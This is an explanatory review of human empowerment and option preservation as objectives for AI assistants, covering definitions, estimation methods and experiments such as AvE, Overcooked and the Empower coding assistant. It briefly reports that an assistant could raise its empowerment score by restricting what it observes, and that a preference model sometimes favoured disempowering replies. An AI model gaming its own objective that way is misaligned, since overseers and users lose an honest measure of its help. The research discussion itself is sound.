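# Human Empowerment and Option Preservation as Objectives for AI Assistants

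## What it means to give a person more options

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI assistants. An assistant with this objective tries to widen the range of outcomes its user can bring about, without trying to work out what the user wants. Under a more modest version, option preservation, the assistant only has to avoid narrowing that range. Both are alternatives to goal inference, in which the assistant estimates what the user wants and acts on the estimate.

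Suppose a woman has until Friday to accept a two-year post abroad. Her assistant, an AI system with access to her email, can accept for her, ask the employer for more time, or look for other offers. A goal-inference assistant finds that she has searched for flats in the new city and complained to a friend about her present job. It estimates, say, an 85 percent chance that she wants the post, and accepts. An assistant that widens her options asks the employer for another week and starts collecting other openings. One that only protects her options could just remind her of the deadline on Thursday, without accepting anything on her behalf.

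If the guess is right, the assistant that accepted the job has served her best, since the matter is settled and she has done no work. If it is wrong, she has to either back out of a job she has formally accepted or go through with it. A careful goal-inference assistant would see that acceptance is hard to undo and check with her first, so the two approaches can easily lead to the same email. They differ in the reasons for sending it and in what happens when the estimate of her wishes is wrong.

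### Why designers want to do without her wishes

To infer a person's goals, an assistant needs a model of how goals lead to behavior. The usual model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often than worse ones but make random mistakes. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), a paper on assistance through empowerment, points out that this approach can fail if people don't behave as the model assumes or if the assistant is considering the wrong candidate goals. For example, if someone puts off answering an offer she badly wants because big decisions frighten her, an assistant using this model would take her delay as a sign that she doesn't want it.

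A person may also have no settled wish for an assistant to find. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) notes that people may not know their own goals and that their preferences change. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adds that observers cannot determine people's goals from their behavior. The flat searches, for example, fit a woman who has decided to go as well as one who is checking whether she could afford to.

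Waiting to see how things turn out does not fix this. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would never regret either choice. If the absence of regret proved a choice right, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. The job offer could easily be similar. If she goes, she will make friends there and be glad she went, but she would also be glad if she stayed. If the assistant asks her a year later whether it guessed correctly, she will say yes either way. Parfit's remedy is to compare how strong her preference would be in each life, but she lives only one of them, so the assistant has to estimate her preference in the other.

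A user's approval in the moment is not a much better guide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants can disempower their users, tested a preference model, which is a program that scores replies during training in place of human raters. The researchers wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out disempowering replies and had the model choose among several answers to each. It sometimes favored a potentially disempowering answer when a harmless one was available. The researchers suggest that people may also favor such answers in the short term. Because they wrote the prompts to provoke the problem, the result is weak evidence of how common it is.

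An assistant that guesses a person's goal wrongly can keep them from reaching it, as Du and colleagues found in a simulation. In the simulation, a person walks across a grid toward a goal, with heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal, so it keeps a list of possible goals and updates their probabilities after each of the person's steps. In one test, the person started in the middle of the grid with blocks on all four sides. The person always reached the goal when the assistant's list held two goals, including the true one, but succeeded in only 55 percent of runs when the true goal was missing. In the failed runs, the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then stopped beside it and did not move again, so the assistant had no new movement to learn from, and the run timed out.

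The same could happen to the woman with the job offer if the assistant accepts it early. She may then stop looking at jobs near home, which is the behavior that would have exposed the mistake.

When the list of goals was short and correct, goal inference succeeded every time and was faster than the goal-blind method that Du and colleagues were proposing. Their result is therefore evidence only against guessing from a bad list. It does not establish whether real assistants have bad lists, though a list of everything a person might want from the next two years of her life is unlikely to be a good one.

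If a person is considering a move abroad, the assistant should ask her what she wants. But *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) focuses on programmers, who make small decisions all day and would find constant questions a burden. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which a coding assistant writes a large block of code based on a mistaken assumption, and the programmer accepts it and then spends time fixing the part that is wrong.

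Even when an assistant correctly guesses what a person wants, it may be unclear who should do the work. Du and colleagues give the example of a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person. Both would get the person down the hallway, but the person would still be the one acting only if the robot cleared a path. Likewise, the woman may want the post and also want to accept it herself.

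The machine that Heitzig and Potham describe does not infer what a person actually wants, but it still needs a model of how people behave given each goal they might have, and that model can be wrong too. They also sketch a compromise in which the machine starts with no information about the person's goals and gradually gives more weight to the ones she seems to hold.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

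Most of this research takes its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trial and error. Four of these terms come up often.

A *state* is how things stand at a given moment, and an *action* is something an agent can do in that state. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes location and speed among its examples of a state, and braking among its examples of an action. In the job case, the state on Wednesday is that the offer is open, Friday is two days away, and she has not resigned from her present job. Sending the acceptance is an action that moves her to a different state.

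A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. "If the employer hasn't replied by Friday noon, accept" is a small part of a policy. She and the assistant each have a policy, and the next state depends on both.

A *reward* is a number that the learning system receives at each step. The system tries to maximize the total over time, so it may accept a bad first month to get a good second year. The designer specifies the reward, which may not match what anyone feels or values.

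A goal-inference assistant looks for a reward that would explain the woman's behavior, then pursues it on her behalf. An empowerment assistant instead gets its reward from how much her actions determine which states follow, formally measured in bits of information. The calculation doesn't consider which of those states she would like.

### Four things people mean by "option"

An option is an outcome a person could bring about, and a menu is the set of options they face at one decision. Two ways of reaching the same outcome count as one option. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two others lead to the same location. Opening all four gives the person no more control than opening just two usable doors that lead to different places.

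People use the word "option" for different things. Some outcomes are *physically reachable*, meaning that nothing about the world rules them out. Some of these are also *within a person's skill and knowledge*. A post in Seoul may be open to applicants from anywhere, but it is of little use to her if the work is in Korean and she doesn't speak it. If the employer grants a later start date to anyone who fills in a form, she can't get one until she learns that the form exists.

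Another set consists of the outcomes she actually *thinks of*. She may know that start dates are negotiable and still never consider asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives a starker example, an orphan who has trained as a monk from a very early age. He can stay a monk or become a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he stays because he has no conception of what the other two lives would be like. He formally has three options, yet it is hard to say that he has chosen among them.

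How much an extra option helps a person also depends on whether its outcome is worth having. If an assistant finds a woman ten more jobs, all worse than her current one, she has ten more options but may be no better off.

Proposals for empowering assistants differ in which of these they measure. In the grid simulation, Du and colleagues had the assistant assume that the person could step into any free neighboring square, so it measured something close to pure physical reach. Heitzig and Potham measure how well people could attain a wide range of possible goals given how they actually behave, including their mistakes and what they know about the assistant. If the model of behavior is good enough, this accounts for skill, knowledge, and some failures to think of an option.

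Worth is the hardest to assess. To tell which of the ten jobs are worth having, the assistant needs some idea of what is good for her. The obvious source is her wishes, but the approach was supposed to work without them. So either the assistant counts outcomes without regard to their worth, or it relies on an unstated judgment about worth, perhaps in the choice of which goals count as possible.

### Adding options and not taking them away

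Looking for other offers adds to the woman's options, while asking for another week keeps an existing option open for longer. She loses nothing by not accepting on Wednesday, but if she still hasn't accepted by Friday night, she could lose the job.

So a rule against reducing her options has to specify what they are compared with. If the baseline is the options she had on Wednesday, she can lose some just because time passes, and no assistant can prevent all of that. Heitzig and Potham consider a constraint under which people's long-term power must not fall over time or below its starting level, and warn that it may be impossible to satisfy. The rule can instead compare her position with what it would have been without the assistant. Non-obstruction, one formal version of option preservation, does this by requiring that switching the AI on leave the person no less able to achieve any goal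 in a given set.

Increasing options and preserving them go wrong in different ways. A useless system that never does anything may perfectly satisfy a non-obstruction rule. A system that maximizes options can get in the way of serious commitments, because nearly all of them rule something out. Myers and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. A family that has a child has fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. Accepting the post is a smaller example, since it rules out most other jobs and places to live for two years. An assistant that aimed only to maximize her options would have a reason to keep stalling the employer.

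Whether an assistant gives a person more options depends largely on what it counts as an option. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the machine sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys a command, because the command may be a mistake and the person loses power if it can't be undone. The machine does eventually obey, because never obeying would prevent the person from attaining the goal behind the command, which is also a loss of power by their measure.

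### What makes a life go well

Whether more options are good for a person depends on what makes something good for a person. Philosophers use *well-being* to mean how well a life goes for the person living it, as distinct from how moral or admirable the life is. Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families, and his classification has become standard.

*Hedonists* hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist friend of the woman with the job offer would want to know how much she would enjoy the two years, how lonely she would be, and how the move would affect her enjoyment of life afterwards.

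*Desire theorists* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. This family of theories is the closest in spirit to goal inference, and it owes much of its popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to the preferences that people reveal in their choices. Parfit describes a case that is a problem for the simple version, on which more fulfilled desires always make a better life. Someone injects you with a drug that gives you a strong desire for another dose every morning, and supplies you with doses for life. The drug brings no pleasure, and you feel no pain as long as you take it on time. You now have many strong desires, all fulfilled, but it seems absurd to say that you have benefited. Parfit thinks it more plausible to look at *global* desires, which concern a whole life or a stretch of one, such as the desire not to be an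 addict. Other desire theorists look to what the person would want if she were fully informed, partly because of cases like the monk's.

*Objective-list theorists* hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit counts knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent among the good things, and being deceived and being deprived of liberty among the bad. If such a list is right, the post might be good for her because she would learn a great deal, even if she never came to like it, and an assistant that tricked her into going would harm her even if she never found out.

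These families of theories overlap. On some hybrid theories, for instance, knowledge is good for you only if you also enjoy it or want it. But the families disagree enough to affect the decision she has to make by Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example much like hers, a highly paid job many miles from friends and family. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could know all the same facts about that job and give opposite advice.

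Assistants that give people more options are appealing largely because they seem to avoid taking sides about what is good for them. The case for such assistants depends on two questions. The first is whether options are *theory-neutral*, meaning that every serious theory of well-being counts them as good, or at least not bad. The second is when adding options does harm. If an assistant sends forty job openings to someone considering an offer, she may choose worse than she would have from two, or be less happy with her choice, which psychologists call choice overload. Seeing the openings may also make her dissatisfied with an offer she had been content with.

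## How empowerment is defined and computed

An assistant that learns by reinforcement needs a number to increase, and for most assistants in this field that number is some version of empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv originally proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a motive for any animal or robot with no particular task. They summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

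### Measuring control in bits

The definition uses two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. If each outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely cards has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has only 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise.

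*Mutual information* is how much of that uncertainty goes away, on average, when you learn something else. For an action A and a later state S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once you know the action. Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with doors to four rooms. If she picks each door equally often, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up. Learning which door she chose removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If she goes to the kitchen half the time and divides the rest evenly among the other rooms, it falls to 1.79 bits. If she always goes to the kitchen, it is zero, because the observer already knew where she would be.

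Mutual information therefore depends on her habits as well as on the building. Klyubin and colleagues took the habits out by using the highest value that any way of choosing could produce. This maximum is the *channel capacity*, a term from the study of communication. Her actions play the part of a message that she sends, the later state is the message that arrives, and the capacity is the most information that can get through. Her empowerment in a state s is

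E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what she perceives after the last action, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. The maximizing p(a) is used only to score the state, not to predict what she will do, so a woman who always goes to the kitchen still has 2 bits of empowerment in the hallway.

When each action has only one possible result, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. Someone who can reach four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and a fifth room raises this to 2.32. A second door to a room they can already enter adds nothing. Each doubling of the number of rooms adds one bit, so going from one room to two adds as much empowerment as going from a hundred to two hundred.

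Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. Suppose a person uses a machine with one button for tea and one for coffee, and each button works with probability 0.9 and otherwise produces the other drink. If she presses both equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the drink. Knowing which button she pressed reduces that to 0.47 bits, so her empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If the drink is random whichever button she presses, her empowerment is 0, even though she still has two buttons and might get either drink. Empowerment also depends on how actions fail. If a failed press produces an empty cup instead of the other drink, her empowerment is 0.9 bits at the same 90 percent success rate, because nobody could mistake a failure for the other order.

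### How far ahead to look

The designer has to choose the *horizon*, which is the number of actions in the sequence. Klyubin and colleagues placed a simulated agent on an open grid where it could stay put or move to any of the four neighboring cells. It could reach 5 cells with one action (2.32 bits of empowerment), 13 with two (3.70 bits) and 61 with five (5.93 bits). In a maze of 100 cells, empowerment with one action ranged from 1 bit in the dead ends to 2.32 in the open spots, and with ten actions it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41.

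With a long enough horizon, these differences disappear. Someone who can walk around a maze indefinitely can reach any cell from any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Only irreversible differences remain, such as those created by a door that locks behind you. A very short horizon misses later effects. Accepting a two-year post abroad hardly changes what a person can do by tomorrow morning, so empowerment measured over one day would barely change.

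The horizon can also change which state has the highest empowerment. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, computed empowerment in a grid divided by a wall with a narrow door. The centers of the two sides scored high with a short horizon, but the door scored highest with a longer one.

### Estimating what nobody can calculate

When actions have uncertain results, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to find the maximum. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then measures how much each sequence's results differ from the average, shifts probability toward the sequences that differ most, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle.

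To compute empowerment, the algorithm needs the probability of every end state after every action sequence. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length five and about 95 trillion of length twenty, although the latter lead to only 841 cells on the open grid. When states vary continuously, like the position of a robot arm, Salge and colleagues report that no general solution exists. For something like a career move, nobody knows the probabilities the algorithm needs.

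The simplest substitute is to try some action sequences and see where they lead. In their grid simulation, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. When states are continuous, almost no two samples are identical, so they measured how widely the end states were spread instead of counting them. On a simulated pendulum, the upright position scored highest, as it does with true empowerment. But Du and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of end states is a good substitute only if noise is low and about the same everywhere. A person sliding around on ice may end up in many different places without controlling which, and would still score high on this measure.

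A *variational bound* avoids this problem by using a neural network to predict which actions were taken, given the states before and after them. The better the predictions, the more information the end state must contain about the actions. Poor predictions can only make the estimate too low, so the result is a lower bound. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) compared the estimates with exact values in worlds of up to 400 states. Maps of the two peaked in the same places, which is what matters for choosing actions. In larger worlds, where the method is most useful, there are no exact values to check it against.

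*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates empowerment by contrastive learning. A network takes a person's current state and action and a batch of later states, and learns to pick out the later state that actually followed. A second network does the same without the action. If the first network gives the true later state a higher score than the second does, the action made that state more likely. The average difference between the scores estimates the mutual information between the action and the later state, up to a constant that doesn't affect the behavior the assistant learns.

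Contrastive estimates have a ceiling. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that a network comparing K candidates gives a loose bound when the true information exceeds log K, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method can use N samples to guarantee more than about log N of information, so the samples needed grow exponentially with the number of bits. This is a drawback for an objective meant for rich environments, though an assistant can still learn from estimates that are too low if those estimates rank situations correctly.

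### Empowerment as people actually behave

The contrastive method also leaves out the maximum in Klyubin and colleagues' definition. It learns from what a person does, so it estimates *effective empowerment*, the information that their actual choices carry about later states. The look-ahead stops with a fixed probability at each step, so the horizon is random and nearer states count for more. The assistant then adds up the scores over time, discounting later ones.

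Ji and colleagues illustrate empowerment and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain. At the peak, with trails leading down every side, the hiker has high empowerment even while standing still. Effective empowerment comes from taking different trails on different occasions.

Effective empowerment is useful for an assistant because it gives no credit for outcomes that a person would never pursue or does not know how to bring about. But if someone has one fixed goal and always takes the same action in the same state, an observer learns nothing new from the action, and the person's effective empowerment is zero even if they get everything they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes this point about anyone who pursues a known goal without randomness. Effective empowerment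 is therefore informative only if people's behavior varies, because their goals differ or they are somewhat erratic.

### A guarantee about reward

None of this establishes that a more empowered person gets more of what they want. Myers and colleagues proved a connection under certain assumptions. Let E be a person's effective empowerment over a very long horizon, and let J be the reward they obtain on average across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let β measure how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones, with 0 meaning that they choose at random. Then

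√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.72. Equivalently, J is at least (e/β) × √E. With β at 5, an E of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27 (E is in natural-logarithm units here, which are a little larger than bits). Because of the square root, doubling the guaranteed reward takes four times the empowerment.

In the proof, where the person ends up over a very long horizon depends on her goal and hardly at all on any single action. Her current action therefore gives information about the distant future only through what it reveals about her goal. It can reveal much about her goal only if some actions serve that goal noticeably better than others, which requires that she have some reward to gain.

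Myers and colleagues assume that goals are spread evenly, so that every pattern of reward over the possible states is equally likely. The argument works for some other spreads too, they say, but in general the objective needs a correction that favors the states people are more likely to want. That correction requires some knowledge of people's wishes, which the method was meant to do without. Ji and colleagues show how bad the uncorrected version can get. In their analysis, an agent learns a set of skills and later picks the best one for a newly revealed reward. If rewards fall unevenly, the skills can carry as much information as you like and still gain the agent almost nothing. (Whether an even spread is a neutral assumption about human lives is a further question.)

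The theorem also requires that the person can eventually reach every state, because otherwise the first step of the proof fails. If someone accidentally does something irreversible, that action carries a lot of information about where they will be in ten years, but perhaps none about what they wanted. Resigning from a job can be irreversible, so the assumption fails in the cases where people would most want an assistant to be careful.

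Finally, the person must be noisily rational. Suppose instead that the labels on the drinks machine are swapped and she doesn't know it. Whenever she wants tea, she presses "tea" and gets coffee. Her choices still reveal her goal perfectly, and the drink still depends entirely on her choice, but she never gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that swapping which goal leads to which result leaves the information unchanged, while the success rate can fall from 90 percent to zero.

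Even where such a guarantee holds, it gives only a lower bound, and a state with a higher bound is not always better. Ji and colleagues prove a similar bound for their skill-learning agents, then give a counterexample to using it to rank states. In the counterexample, an agent can reliably reach either of two places from one state. From another state, it can aim for any of three places but often ends up in the wrong one. The first state has more empowerment, but the second has a higher average reward. In continuous worlds, the bound itself fails. An agent that could set a room's temperature to any of a million values between 20 and 20.1 degrees would have about 20 bits of empowerment, even though nobody in the room would notice the difference.

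### What counts as a different state

The thermostat's score is so high because the room's description is precise to ten-millionths of a degree. Klyubin and colleagues found the same dependence on description when they put a pushable box on their open grid. When the agent's sensor recorded the box's position, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it. When the sensor left the box out, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves more generally that empowerment over observations matches empowerment over states only when the end states that matter produce different observations.

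In the job offer example, a designer could record only whether the woman accepted, which gives two outcomes, or the full text of her reply, which gives a vast number, nearly all of them the same decision in different words. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either description. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes may learn to raise its score by doing so.

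With a better description, the assistant would still not know which states are worth reaching. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case with four goals that a person might have and seven unrelated switches. The assistant can let the person move toward the goals, which freezes the switches, or it can free the switches and block the goals. The person has three steps. With the switches free, each step has eight distinguishable results (flip one of the seven, or none), so three steps give 9 bits. With the goals open, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would free the switches and leave the person unable to reach any of the four goals.

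This calculation counts whole histories instead of end states, but the original definition gives the same ranking, with 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 for the goals. The example is artificial, and a designer who noticed the switches could leave them out of the description, but only by deciding that they don't matter to people. With measures of power that start from a list of possible goals, the designer makes that decision openly when choosing the list.

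### Influence in the other direction

People also want the world to affect them, since that is how they learn. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the information that flows from what it observes to what it does. This is empowerment with the roles of agent and environment reversed, so in a two-player poker game, one player's plasticity is the other's empowerment. The paper proves that over any stretch of time, an agent's empowerment and plasticity cannot add up to more than a fixed limit, which depends on how many actions and observations are possible. If either one reaches that limit, the other must be zero.

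They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch. In the room at one end, the switch does nothing and the light goes on and off at random. The switch has more control in each room along the row, until it controls the light completely in the last one. The mouse sees only whether the light is on, which gives it at most one bit of information per step. It gets new information each time it looks in the random room, but none in the last room, where it can already predict what it will see. An assistant that maximized a person's empowerment would move them toward that last room, where they would learn nothing new from what they see.

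Most people are probably far from that limit. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a seminar where Abel presented the result, Hadi notes that an agent with little empowerment and little plasticity can gain both at once. The limit also applies only within a single period, so the woman with the job offer could spend Wednesday and Thursday listening to the employer and her friends, with little influence over what they say, and decide on Friday.

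## Assistants trained to increase a person's empowerment

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed that a robot should choose its actions to raise the empowerment of the person it works with. This was meant to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human, because robots have no workable definition of harm. In one of the paper's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, and low when the robot stands right beside the person, in the way. If the person is nowhere near the laser, the robot has no reason to block it.

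Salge and Polani combined the person's empowerment with the robot's own empowerment, which gives the robot a reason to stay in working order, and with a measure of how much the person's actions affect what the robot perceives, which gives it a reason to stay responsive. They assumed that the robot already had an accurate model of what each action would do. Later researchers trained assistants and tested whether people did better with the assistants' help.

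### Clearing blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues trained their assistant, AvE (Assistance via Empowerment), on the reward

R = R₀ + c × E

where E is the person's estimated empowerment and R₀ covers whatever matters regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The weight c sets how much empowerment counts.

In the grid simulation with the heavy blocks, the person always succeeded with the empowerment assistant, which observes the blocks and the person but keeps no list of possible goals. Runs with this assistant took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for goal inference with a correct list of two goals and 1.91 for an assistant that knew the goal. Goal inference succeeded in 55 percent of runs when its list of two goals was wrong, and in 50 percent, its lowest rate, when its list contained every square on the grid. The full list always included the true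 goal, so goal inference can fail when its list is too long as well as when it is wrong.

In both scenarios that Du and colleagues report, the person started out trapped, so almost any goal called for the same help. When the person was trapped in a corner instead of the center, goal inference with the wrong list of possible goals still succeeded 92 percent of the time.

Their second test used *Lunar Lander*, a video game most people find very hard, in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. Du and colleagues added a copilot, a program that shares the controls and overrides the player when it rates another action much higher. The copilot observed the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags. Both versions of the copilot got a reward for landing at the right site, and one also got a small empowerment bonus, estimated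 by simulating 10 random continuations and measuring the spread of the final positions. The bonus is larger for a slow, steady craft, which can still go in many directions, than for a plunging one, which will hit the ground in about the same place whatever the player does.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33 percent of rounds with the bonus and 17 percent without it (p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the game easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated their own control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but left them with less control of the side thrusters, even though the method is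 meant to increase people's control.

The lander study was also less goal-agnostic than the grid simulation. Both copilots were rewarded for landing at the flags and could see the player's inputs, so both could earn more reward by inferring where the player was heading. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues described this as a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance. The study is therefore evidence for adding empowerment to an ordinary reward, but not for using empowerment alone.

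The same reviewer gave the example of a wheelchair that uses the spread measure. The measure counts unpredictable outcomes as control, so the wheelchair would favor crossing through traffic over using a pedestrian crossing.

### Counting another agent's choices

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator in which to try out what the person might do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for a reward that an assistant could estimate just by watching. Their assistant observes another agent, the leader, and gets a reward for the leader's *choice*, which they measured in three ways:

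- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach within a given number of steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after those steps, so unlikely states count for less.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in their larger tests because it takes the least computation. In one test, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader had 55 percent of the maximum immediate choice with a cooperative partner, compared with 19 percent with a partner that moved randomly. An assistant trained to increase the leader's immediate choice helped about as much as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants trained to increase the leader's immediate choice protected it from pursuers better than assistants trained on its reward. Franzmeyer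 and colleagues think this is because the leader's immediate choice changes from moment to moment, whereas its reward in tag changes mainly when it gets caught.

They also tried a task that involved no movement. An assistant handed out three types of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the types. The consumers failed to get what they wanted in 34 percent of attempts when the assistant gave out resources at random. This fell to 8 percent when the assistant learned from their preferences, and to between 7 and 8 percent when it maximized their choice.

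In the apple and tag games, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so those two tests don't show whether an assistant could learn it by watching the leader. The measure also, oddly, gives a higher score to someone torn between two job offers than to someone with one clearly better offer. If an assistant negotiated better terms for one offer until the torn person had no doubts, that person's score would fall.

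### Learning from what the person does

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gets its reward from effective empowerment, which it estimates from the state of the world and the person's actions. On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, it learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

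Myers and colleagues also tested it in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They compared four assistants in three kitchen layouts, pairing each assistant with a program that imitated human players. The table gives the average scores.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
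| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment performed best in every layout. But the assistant that inferred the cook's reward was no better than a random one in two layouts and far worse in the third, so beating it is weak evidence that empowerment would beat goal inference done well.

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot, and then add another to it. A different pot was already nearly full, but filling that one would have done less to make the cook's action matter. No real people took part in these experiments, and the paper notes that real people may behave differently from the simulated cook.

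### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models with a method called Empower, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their assistant observes the code typed so far and suggests what comes next, which the programmer accepts or rejects. The assistant learns during training how much to suggest.

Each training example started with a finished program cut at a random point. A language model calculated the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the actual continuation. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens up to any point gives the probability of the continuation up to that point. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and then stop.

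Suppose a programmer has typed "for i", and the program continues with "in range(n):" and then the body of the loop. The model might give "in" a probability of 0.99, "range" 0.97 and the opening bracket 0.99, which multiply to 0.95. If it gives "n" only 0.6, because the loop could run over many things, the product falls to 0.57. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest "in range(" and leave the rest to the programmer. With a threshold of 0.06, it would also fill in "n):" and stop before the loop body, which the model predicts poorly.

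Ellis and colleagues used roughly those thresholds, 0.8 in simulations and 0.06 with real people. The second is quite permissive, since it allows a run of twenty tokens that are each only 87 percent likely.

The assistants trained on 4,138 problems from programming competitions. The method is meant to learn from code that people wrote, but in these experiments another language model wrote the solutions. For the simulated tests, a language model also played the programmer on 554 new problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens of its own.

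Gemma 3 27B, acting as the programmer, solved 17 to 18 percent of the problems with an Empower assistant, depending on which of three models the assistant was built from. With the best alternative for each model, it solved 7 to 10 percent. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained to suggest a fixed 10 or 20 tokens. The fixed-length training helped little or not at all, which suggests that it matters where a suggestion stops, not just that it is short. Empower also scored highest on a measure that discounted each success by how much text the programmer had to read and write.

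When a larger model played the programmer, one of the three assistants had a smaller advantage, 21.8 percent against 19.8, a difference within the margin of error. The first version of the paper claimed an average improvement of 192 percent over a trained baseline. Only the largest gap in its results is about that big, and the abstract of the ICML version omits the figure. None of the simulations included a programmer working without an assistant.

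### The 18-person study

Eighteen people then tried an Empower assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks around a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes on it alone and then 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

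Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 percent) said they would most enjoy using Empower in practice (p = 0.015). The p-value matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether Empower is better. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. Seventeen participants said they had to delete less of Empower's work. Sixty-one percent ranked its suggestions as more relevant, but this difference is not significant (p = 0.24).

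Participants accepted 8.08 percent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 percent of the other assistant's. But Empower made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so people accepted an average of about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, at 44 characters compared with 82, so it showed each person about 9,000 characters in total, while the other assistant showed about 27,000.

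People may therefore have preferred Empower simply because it interrupted them less. An untrained assistant with a tighter limit would have been a useful comparison, but the study didn't include one. Ellis and colleagues report what people liked, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved more of the problem or solved it faster.

### How much of empowerment is left

Empower never calculates how much a programmer can influence the finished program. Its link to empowerment is an inequality. The effective empowerment of writing the next token is the information that the token carries about the later text, and this can't exceed the token's entropy:

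I(token; later text) ≤ H(token)

If the next token is predictable, its entropy is low, so the programmer gives up little empowerment by letting the assistant write it. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single example, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the actual next token.

The inequality holds in only one direction, so a token can be hard to predict without being an important decision, and the assistant will still stop there. For example, a programmer might call a variable "total" or "count", and the program would run identically. The wording of the woman's reply to the job offer raised the same problem.

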